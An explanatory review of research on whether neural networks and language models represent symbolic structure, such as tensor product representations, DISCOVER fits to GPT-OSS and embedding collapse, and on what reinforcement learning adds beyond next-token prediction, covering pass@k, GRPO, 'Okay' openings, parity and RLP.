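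### Equal accuracy, different mechanisms

Li and Webb, whose small networks learned the same two patterns, measured how far each network relied on abstract labels. They calculated the average difference between a network's activity on ABA and on ABB examples, added this difference to its activity on a new ABA problem, and checked whether it gave the ABB answer. The share of problems on which the answer switched is the flip rate. They measured it when each network first reached 95 percent accuracy:

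| Tokens in the vocabulary | Rules in training | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 95 |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100 |

The networks in the second and third rows both solved new problems, but only those trained on ten rules responded to the edit. A low flip rate shows only that this edit doesn't work, not that the network has no symbols. The low rate is consistent, though, with the failure of the networks with a vocabulary of 100 when Li and Webb swapped the tokens' roles. With much longer training, the networks with small vocabularies also developed a high flip rate, long after their accuracy had stopped improving, as in grokking.

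Li and Webb reproduced only the first of the three stages. Their networks found the rule with symbol abstraction heads but applied it differently, by rotating the internal representation of the two candidate tokens so that the correct one ended up where the output layer reads. Li and Webb suspect that the other two stages need a greater variety of rules, but they have not tested this.

They conclude that varied data matters more than architecture, since networks without attention also reached a flip rate of 100 percent. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found a larger role for architecture. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a running memory, developed graded, symbol-like variables for numbers, while shallow transformers learned very different solutions.

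### Tensor product representations

Information passes between attention heads as vectors, or lists of numbers. Simply adding the vectors for the words in a sentence would lose their order, because *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* would give the same total.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, called a tensor product representation. Each item (the filler) has a vector, and so does each position (the role). The network combines each filler with its role and adds up the results. Suppose that the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, that the role "first" is (1, 1), and that the role "second" is (1, −1). Then:

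CA = 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (4, 2)

AC = 1 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) = (4, −2)

The two orders now have different vectors, and simple arithmetic recovers the letters. The vector for CA is (4, 2). Half the sum of the two numbers is 3, so the first letter is C, and half their difference is 1, so the second is A. The vector doesn't look like a pair of letters, which is why inspecting a network's vectors by eye reveals so little.

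In larger systems, the filler is also a vector, and the tensor product multiplies each of the filler's numbers by each of the role's numbers. A filler (2, 5) in the role (1, −1) gives 2, −2, 5 and −5. The method works for any filler in any role because the system stores fillers and roles separately and combines them the same way each time.

### An equation for a network that reverses lists

Smolensky proposed this as a way networks *could* represent structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks come to represent structure this way without being designed to.

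Their first example was a recurrent network that reverses lists of one to six letters. An encoder compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder generates the reversed list from that vector alone. The researchers trained ten copies on 50,000 lists, and all ten correctly reversed every new list in the test. There are about 309 million possible six-letter lists, so the networks had not memorized the answers.

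The 64 numbers must contain every letter and its position, since the decoder has nothing else to work from. To find out how they are arranged, McCoy and colleagues used a method called DISCOVER. They fitted the equation

E = W(f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + …) + b

to the encoder's output E. Here f_i is the vector for the i-th letter, r_i is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result into 64 numbers. The researchers then discarded the encoder, gave the decoder the equation's output and counted how often it still wrote the whole reversed list correctly.

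The result depends on how roles are defined. When each role combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right, the decoder was right at least 99.98 percent of the time in all ten copies. Positions counted from the right alone did nearly as well, which makes sense for reversal, while positions counted from the left did poorly. Giving every letter the same role, which discards the order, also failed. Defining a letter's role by its neighbours did worse than the two-sided positions, despite having 729 roles to fit instead of 21, so more adjustable values do not guarantee a better fit.

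The researchers repeated the test with four kinds of network, including transformers, on copying, reversing and interleaving lists. With two-sided positions, the average was above 99 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3 percent in the other. Networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter, could be approximated fairly well without any positions.

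The equation treats all letters alike, but it covers only lists of up to six letters. Those lists have 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 two-sided positions, and a list of seven needs seven more, for which the equation has no vectors. McCoy and colleagues tested only the lengths used in training, so their result shows that these networks bind letters to positions but not whether they could reverse a longer list.

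### Full stops in seven language models

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS 20B, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model has a vector for every token at every layer. The researchers chose the vector of the full stop, which might hold information about the whole preceding sentence.

They trained a separate small network to reconstruct the sentence or list from this vector. It was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" and usually right more than 85 percent of the time for lists of three to five nouns. For complex sentences, where every word had to match, it was usually right more than half the time. They then replaced the full stop's vector with the vector given by the fitted equation. The reconstructions stayed perfect for the simple sentences and were about as accurate as before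 for the lists.

The small network reconstructed more complex sentences from the equation's approximations than from the model's own vectors. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96 percent from the approximations and 71 percent from the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues think that the language model has a noisy symbolic structure, and that the equation is a cleaner copy of it. The roles that worked best here were positions in the word order, not grammatical roles such as subject and object.

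A weakness of this test is that the language model itself may never use the information in the form that the small network extracted from the vectors.

### Replacing and editing GPT-OSS's representations

To test whether a language model uses the structure, the researchers replaced the vectors for every variable token of the problem, in all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, and let the model write its own answer. GPT-OSS is an open-weight model from OpenAI. They tested it in four domains:

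| Domain | Example problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Logic | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. What follows? | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Computer code | Run a function that puts Q at the front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Language | Put "The detective recognized the astronaut" into the present tense | The detective recognizes the astronaut. |

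Three of the six tasks were in the language domain. With its own vectors, GPT-OSS solved 76 percent of the logic problems, correctly made 94 percent of the sentences passive, and scored above 96 percent on the other four tasks. With the equation's vectors, its average accuracy fell by at most 2.36 points, and the largest drop was in arithmetic.

The roles had to be specific to each task, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter in the list called x". Each token's vector also had to include the tokens before it, as the model did worse when the equation gave each token only its own filler and role.

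Because the equation is a sum, a researcher can remove one term and add another. To move *polite* from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the term for *polite* as the object's adjective and added the term for *polite* as the subject's adjective. The model should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". These are some of the results:

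| Edit | Expected answer given (%) |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an arithmetic expression | 97.8 |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0 |
| Move a phrase such as "near the gardener" | 89.2 |
| Move a clause such as "who the painter advised" | 95.8 |
| Average of all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3 |

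The model's answers therefore depend on the structure that the equation describes. The researchers could usually change an item by editing only its own vector. This worked much less well for roles, because the model spreads information about structure over many tokens.

The researchers also tested whether the model combines items with roles or has a separate entry for each pairing, such as "*scientist* as subject". They refitted the equation without some of the pairings and tested it on sentences and lists that contained them. If each pairing had its own entry, the equation could place those items only by chance, which would be right one time in six with three missing pairings. In almost all the networks, including GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic, the equation did substantially better than chance as the number of missing pairings grew. Arithmetic may be different because pretrained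 models rely on partial heuristics for it, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

### Symbols that never appeared in training

The networks had already been trained on the pairings that McCoy and colleagues withheld from their equation. A network can represent familiar combinations systematically and still fail on new ones. In a 2020 study, networks trained on sentences where *hedgehog* appeared only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic representations only for the combinations it covers.

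Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, set a harder test with new symbols. They trained transformers with 60 to 75 million parameters from scratch on logic problems with written steps. A problem might give the rule "If A then B" and the fact A, and ask whether B is true. Each symbol was a single token, drawn from a set of between 150 and 9,600, and the vocabulary also contained 100 tokens that were never used in training. The loss covered only the written steps and the answer. Including the questions in the loss made these models worse, in contrast to Lin and colleagues' results with invented facts.

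All the networks did well on problems with familiar symbols. When one or more symbols came from the unused tokens, the ordinary transformer failed. It skipped the new symbol in its written steps or replaced it with a familiar one. Next-token training had lowered the probability of every token that never came next, so the network had learned not to write the unused ones.

The second cause is what Lazić and colleagues call embedding collapse. An embedding is the vector that represents a token. Many transformers use the same set of vectors to read tokens and to score possible next tokens, and during training the vectors of unused tokens became nearly identical. The researchers proved a bound on the distance d between the vectors of two unused tokens after one step of gradient descent:

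new d ≤ (1 − λη + η·r²·p) × old d

Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay (which shrinks all weights slightly at each step), r is the largest length of the network's final internal vector, and p is the highest probability that the network still gives to either token. Once the network fits its data well, p is close to zero, and the distance shrinks whenever r²p is less than λ. With the invented values λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1 and a negligible p, each step multiplies the distance by at most 0.999, so at most 37 percent of it is left after 1,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 5,000. Training does not reward keeping the two tokens apart. In experiments with the more complicated optimizer developers normally use, the vectors collapsed even without weight decay.

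A tensor product representation fails in the same way if two fillers share a vector. In the letter example, if B and C both had the value 2, AB and AC would have identical codes, however well the network handled roles. Either way, these transformers did not meet Marcus's criterion of treating familiar and unfamiliar items alike.

Lazić and colleagues tried several remedies, alone and together:

- **Copy attention** is an extra set of heads that adds the embeddings of input tokens directly to the output, which makes it easier to write a token that appears in the problem. With 9,600 training symbols, it was enough for problems with one new symbol. It failed when all the symbols were new, however many the network had trained on.
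- **Frozen embeddings** keep their random starting values, which are easy to tell apart. With them, all the networks could reason with new symbols, and those with copy attention were more accurate.
- **Resetting** the embeddings to random values every 100 steps also worked, given enough different symbols, copy attention or both.

Freezing and resetting embeddings has a drawback, since general-purpose models normally benefit from trainable ones. The experiments also covered only small networks and one kind of logic. Invented names usually split into several familiar tokens, so a large language model rarely receives a token it was never trained on. The result is therefore mostly evidence about what next-token training teaches by default. The networks learned a procedure for the symbols in their data, and extending it to any symbol required both varied data and a change of design.

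### What a good approximation proves

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm. Changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network must have the same effect on their answers. Large networks rarely meet this standard perfectly, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate abstraction. Researchers can measure how close the match is by the share of such changes that have the same effect. The 90.3 percent average for the edits to GPT-OSS is a score of this kind.

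A high score means little if the researcher has too much freedom in matching parts of the network to parts of the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match any network to any algorithm. With such mappings, its experiments reached over 80 percent agreement in untrained networks with random weights. Restricting the mapping to linear functions removes the problem.

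DISCOVER uses a restricted equation that multiplies fillers by roles, adds the results and applies a single linear step. Several reasonable choices of role failed, which would not happen if the equation could fit anything. The evidence is a little weaker for GPT-OSS, because the successful set of roles was also the largest in five of the six tasks. However, McCoy and colleagues report evidence that its size does not explain the result.

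The researchers also choose the roles themselves, and the equation can fit even when those roles are more detailed than the ones the network uses. For example, roles that record positions from both the left and the right would fit a network that tracks only positions from the left. The equation describes the finished vectors but doesn't explain how the network computes them or what later layers do with them. Patching is better suited to those questions because it can locate the heads that create the labels and those that use them.

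Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network either implements a symbol system or leaves its systematic behavior unexplained. McCoy and colleagues place their results between these two options and argue for limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks approach symbol systems without ever quite becoming one. The noisy full stops and the edits that fail about one time in ten support this view. Limitivism is less reassuring about reliability than full implementation would be, because small errors add up over a long problem. The study tested only short tasks, each of which a simple program could solve perfectly.

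### Did prediction produce the structure?

Smolensky et al. (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, designed a language for symbolic programs and a way to turn these programs into a kind of transformer that can, in principle, carry out any computation. They note that this shows what such networks can compute, not what they can learn. Studying trained models could show whether training finds such a solution, but most large ones were trained on more than next-token prediction.

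The best evidence that a language model *uses* symbolic structure comes from GPT-OSS, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. The full-stop results are better evidence about prediction alone, because the equation also fitted GPT-2 XL and Pythia 12B, which are base models. That test shows only that the structure is present, whereas Yang and colleagues' tests did show models using it. However, the GPT-2 models, the clearest case of prediction alone, were the ones without robust symbol abstraction heads. GPT-2 is old and small, so its failure may be due to scale rather than the lack of post-training.

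Li and Webb's small transformers are clearer evidence because they developed symbol abstraction heads when trained only to predict the last token of a sequence. Prediction can therefore produce part of the mechanism when the data is varied enough, but these networks were trained only on abstract patterns. Neither Yang's group nor McCoy's ran its tests on the same model before and after post-training, a comparison that would show what each stage contributed.

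Lazić and colleagues did make that comparison for embedding collapse. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that Google left unused for later purposes. The table gives the average cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Parameters | Base model, unused tokens | Base model, ordinary tokens | Instruction-tuned, unused tokens | Instruction-tuned, ordinary tokens |
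|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The collapse was already present in the base models, so post-training did not cause it, and it was weaker in the larger models. It also slowed learning when the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter model was trained further on logic problems. The model reached about 90 percent accuracy in under 500 steps with adjectives or letters as symbols, but needed about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens.

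## What reinforcement learning adds to a model trained on prediction

Few researchers have looked for symbolic structure in the same model before and after post-training, but many have compared how well it solves problems. Reinforcement learning usually raises a base model's accuracy in mathematics by a wide margin. It might do this by giving the model reasoning abilities it did not have. Or the model may have already learned to reason by predicting text but rarely done so, and reinforcement learning only makes it reason more often. In that case, most of the ability came from prediction.

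GRPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has the model write several answers to each problem and makes answer i more or less likely according to a weight called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − m) / (s + ε)

r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond its ability. This is one reason to expect reinforcement learning to work mostly on problems the model can already sometimes solve.

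### Fixing two opening tokens

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid et al., October 2026) shows that a base model can solve many more math problems when researchers write the first two tokens of its answer and let it continue. The main model was Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public. The first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was the word "Okay". With this opening, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a version of Olmo that had gone through reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72 to 87 percent, about the level that reinforcement learning reached.

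The openings contain no hint about the problem, and the researchers found them without using any correct answers. They listed the openings that the model was most likely to write and sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems after each one. They then chose the opening whose answers agreed most often.

Reinforcement learning raised the probability of these openings from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. This change alone can improve accuracy. For example, if a model solves 80 percent of problems after "Okay" and 35 percent after any other opening, starting with "Okay" 65 percent of the time instead of 14 percent raises its overall accuracy from 41 to 64 percent, even though it continues from each opening exactly as before.

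The real models behaved similarly. When Wang and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same preceding text, the models' next-token probabilities differed most in the first two positions and only slightly afterwards. The base version of Olmo also matched the trained version's accuracy when it continued from an opening the trained version had written.

Answer length does not explain the gain from "Okay". The word did make Olmo's answers longer, from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average, and written steps add computation. But some other openings led to answers about twice as long as those after "Okay", and accuracy still fell below the model's normal level. "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave 69 to 71 percent accuracy, but at the start of a later paragraph it gave 23 to 30 percent, which is worse than leaving it out.

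### "Chicken" and "duck duck goose"

Olmo's training had a middle stage, after the bulk of pretraining and before post-training, that used next-token prediction on a selected mixture of texts. The mixture included synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that AI models generated. "Okay" opened 83 percent of them. To find out whether this association gave the word its effect, Wang and colleagues edited the mixture and trained Olmo on 10 billion tokens of it, starting from the same checkpoint each time. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in percent:

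| Edit to the training text | What the researchers supplied | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "okay" becomes "chicken" | the opening "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 |
| in addition, "Question:" labels become "Okay," | the opening "Okay" | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "step by step" becomes "duck duck goose" | the instruction "Think duck duck goose" | 6 | 17 |
| "step by step" becomes "duck duck goose" | the instruction "Think step by step" | 12 | 15 |

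A model that had to start with "Chicken" invented a problem about chicken nuggets. After the edit, it solved the problem it was given and still used "chicken" to mean the bird elsewhere. Scores are below 78 percent because this training was a tenth as long as the released model's.

"Okay" stopped improving accuracy only when the researchers put it in front of questions, after which the model responded to it by writing a new question. Renaming alone did not stop the effect, because the word had already improved accuracy before the middle stage.

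The last two rows are relevant to the 2022 discovery that "Let's think step by step" elicits reasoning. Although "Duck duck goose" doesn't describe what the model should do, it worked about as well once it had appeared in the same places, so the original phrase's effect may not depend on the model understanding it. However, the scores are low, and "Think step by step" gained 3 points even though it was no longer in the mixture, so small differences between these figures mean little.

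Olmo learned all this with the next-token loss, but its developers had added many demonstrations of long deliberation to the training text. Prediction alone was therefore enough only if "alone" allows training text beyond ordinary human writing. Models trained with reinforcement learning often write such demonstrations, and if they wrote these, some of what reinforcement learning produces reached the base model through its data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations may make the effect unusually strong, and they found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. Their study covers reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, so it provides little evidence about the longer pipelines behind commercial systems.

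### Solving a problem at least once in many attempts

Another way to test what a base model can already do is to give it many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a score called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, then

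pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves A on 20 percent of attempts and B on 2 percent. Afterwards it solves A on 90 percent and never solves B:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on one attempt, but it has lost a problem that the base model could solve.

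Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning helps a model find reasoning paths it already has, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new reasoning patterns.

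A base model given hundreds of attempts could reach some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one chain of thought was sound. The programming results showed the same trend, and a program that has to pass many tests is hard to guess.

### Why pass@256 falls

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reproduced the decline but dispute what it means. During training, a model typically gets eight attempts at each problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of 1/8, at which pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is already within about a million-billionth of 1. Further training on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256 and only concentrates the model on the solutions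 it already produces most often, at the expense of rare ones that may solve other problems.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent. BBG is their own method, which skips problems once the model solves them often enough:

| Benchmark | Model | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | base | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500 | GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 93.0 |
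| MATH-500 | BBG | 75.6 | 86.3 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | base | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 | BBG | 9.9 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 63.3 |

Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Standard reinforcement learning made some of them solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the total solved fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO's weights would be zero when every attempt fails, so they gave wrong answers a reward of −1, which pushes the model away from its usual mistakes.

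This weakens Yue and colleagues' argument more than it supports the opposite one. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so it may have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. The most striking gain, 10 points on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems out of 30.

Cai and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they took 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on the teacher's written solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models learned the new reasoning from text, through ordinary supervised training on the teacher's solutions,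 and reinforcement learning made it reliable. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

### Parity with few worked examples

Making existing reasoning more frequent can matter a great deal. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) proves this for parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s), the example that illustrated Malach's earlier theorem. The training text mixes long and short examples, and a share p of them are long. For the bits 1 0 1 1 0, a long example gives the parity after each bit, 1 1 0 1 1, while a short example gives only the final parity, 1.

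Like Malach's predictors, a network learns quickly from the examples with written steps but almost nothing from the short ones when there are many bits. It therefore learns to write a long, correct answer with probability p and to guess otherwise. Half its guesses are right, so its accuracy on sampled answers is p + (1 − p)/2, or 62.5 percent when p = 0.25.

Models often answer by greedy decoding, which means picking the most likely token at every step. The first token of a long answer is always the first bit, since the parity of one bit is the bit itself. A short guess matches the first bit half the time. The first bit is therefore the most likely first token, with probability p + (1 − p)/2. Once the network has written it, there are two ways to go on:

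- Continuing with a long answer has weight p.
- Stopping has weight (1 − p)/2, because half of the short answers begin with this token and end there.

Greedy decoding continues only if p > (1 − p)/2, that is, if p > 1/3. When p = 0.25, continuing has weight 0.25 and stopping has weight 0.375, so the network writes the first bit and stops. Its answer is right half the time, which is no better than chance.

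Now let the network write many answers and train it further on the correct ones only:

| What the network writes | Share of all answers | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Short and correct by luck | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Short and wrong | 0.375 | 0 |

Long answers now make up 40 percent of the network's training text, up from 25 percent (0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4). The network still can't compute parity in one step, so its short answers remain guesses. But continuing now has probability 0.4, while each of the two short answers has 0.3, so greedy decoding writes out every step and gets every answer right.

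In general, one round turns p into 2p/(1 + p), which doubles the odds of a long answer. If one example in 100 is long, the odds start at 1 to 99 and have to pass 1 to 2, which takes six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this works with a reasonable amount of training for simple linear predictors, provided long examples are not exponentially rare.

Transformers behaved the same way. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, networks trained only on next-token prediction were still at chance after about 10 million examples. When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning, accuracy under greedy decoding rose to 100 percent within a tiny fraction of that many samples, and the answers grew from 1 token to 50. Starting reinforcement learning too early sometimes failed because the network hadn't yet learned the long examples. With 11 or 12 bits, next-token training eventually succeeded.

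Whether reinforcement learning created an ability here depends on the test. Under greedy decoding, the network went from useless to perfect. But its sampled answers already showed the ability before this training, and a majority vote over 101 of them would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Giving the network the first two tokens of a long answer should also work, since only long examples have a second digit. This would be like starting Olmo's answer with "Okay".

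The same approach worked on multiplication, where answers given without working are almost always wrong. Tsilivis and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks from scratch on products of five-digit numbers, a quarter of them with the working written out. Accuracy under greedy decoding stayed near zero until reinforcement learning raised it to about 100 percent. With seven-digit numbers and working in only a tenth of the examples, the network never learned to write out the working, so reinforcement learning had no long answers to reinforce.

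### Combining skills that the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can do more than amplify skills a model already has. They invented 25 functions that change strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 drops any letter that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts each character between « and ». Applying func_16 to *aab* and then func_15 gives «a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b».

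Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately through next-token training. It then trained on pairs of nested functions, using either reinforcement learning or rejection fine-tuning, which is next-token training on the model's own correct answers. Both versions were tested on functions that had not appeared in this second stage. With two nested functions, the model got 64 percent right after reinforcement learning and 15 percent after rejection fine-tuning. With three, which neither version had practised, it got 27 percent and at most 2.6 percent, respectively.

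On problems with five nested functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On easy problems the lead shrank with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' results. Yuan and colleagues therefore suspect that the earlier tests mostly used problems that base models could already solve, so the models did not need to learn anything new during reinforcement learning.

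The model's skill was still not robust. It scored 64 percent on two functions, which implies an 80 percent chance of getting each one right if the chances are independent. At that rate it should have scored 51 percent on three functions, almost twice its actual score.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a transformer on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. Reinforcement learning first made the single steps more reliable. The network then began to merge several steps into one valid step and reuse the merged steps on other problems. Rejection fine-tuning helped early but levelled off and produced many invalid shortcuts. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to simplify Boolean circuits. After training, it found short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely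 found in 1,024 attempts before. The merged steps also worked with new variables, as a rule over variables should.

Other experiments found narrower effects. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of algebra problems in which each result fed into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems if earlier training had included chains of two. Otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the problems separately. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models got better at separate mathematical skills but mostly failed to combine them, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

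Studies of the networks' internals have not settled the matter either. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes which outputs are likely but does not change a model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but a significant one by the end.

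Distinguishing single steps from whole solutions resolves part of the dispute. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It will solve the problem about six times in a million attempts, and 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises the chance per step to 90 percent, the model will solve the long problem 35 percent of the time. The base model could already do every step some of the time, but it would almost never complete the whole solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a similar view, that training on solvable subtasks builds solutions the base model lacked.

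Two surveys attribute the conflicting findings to different conditions. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that longer training can shift a model from common solutions to rare ones that earn a high reward.

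### Rewarding the model for better predictions

All these experiments train a model on prediction first and then on reward. Two research groups have tried to combine the two by rewarding a model for reasoning before it predicts the next token of a text.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft, call their version Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). The model reads part of a text, writes a chain of thought, and then names the token it expects next. The reward is 1 if the text really continues that way and 0 if not. Any text can therefore serve as an exercise with an answer key. They trained on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, and only at the tokens that a small model found hard to predict. The starting model was a version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The table shows how often each model predicted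 the next token correctly, in percent:

| Model | Easier tokens | Medium | Harder tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting at once | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, thinking first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After RPT, thinking first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Thinking made the starting model's predictions much worse, probably because the model had learned to solve problems rather than to predict text. After RPT, thinking helped a little. When Dong and colleagues then applied ordinary reinforcement learning to other mathematics problems, the RPT model reached 58.3 percent and the starting model 52.7. A third model, trained on the same text with the ordinary next-token loss, fell to 10.7 percent and recovered only to 13.0 after reinforcement learning. The solutions in that text are much shorter than a reasoning model's chain of thought, which may be why training on them lowered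 the score so much.

Since the starting model could already reason, RPT's results do not show what this reward would do for a base model. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, at NVIDIA, make this criticism, and tested their own method on one. Their reward is

r = ln P(next token | text and thought) − ln P(next token | text)

The second probability comes from a slightly older average of the same network, which predicts the token without first generating a thought. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is ln 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. In the detective novel, the reward for a thought that identifies the culprit with certainty would be the full 1.61, because it isn't averaged over the rest of the book.

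Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using a billion tokens of academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages, with one randomly chosen token per document as the target. For comparison, they continued ordinary next-token training on the same tokens. They then gave all the models identical post-training. The table shows average scores on benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Overall |
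|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.4 | 34.5 | 30.3 |
| More next-token training | 30.8 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| RLP | 31.7 | 39.7 | 36.0 |
| Base model, then post-training | 34.3 | 42.4 | 39.3 |
| More next-token training, then post-training | 34.6 | 42.7 | 39.9 |
| RLP, then post-training | 36.0 | 45.7 | 42.5 |

In mathematics, further next-token training on the same text produced almost all of the gain, and RLP added one point. RLP's advantage was mainly in science, where further next-token training lowered the score. RLP's overall lead over further next-token training shrank from 5 points to under 3 after post-training. RLP also raised the overall average of a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model from 42.8 to 61.3 percent, though before post-training that model's score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, fell from 70.6 to 57.2.

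RLP's only task is predicting ordinary text, with no answer key, so in one sense it is still training by prediction alone. But the model learns from its own attempts at reasoning and from how much they helped it predict the text, which the next-token loss does not measure.
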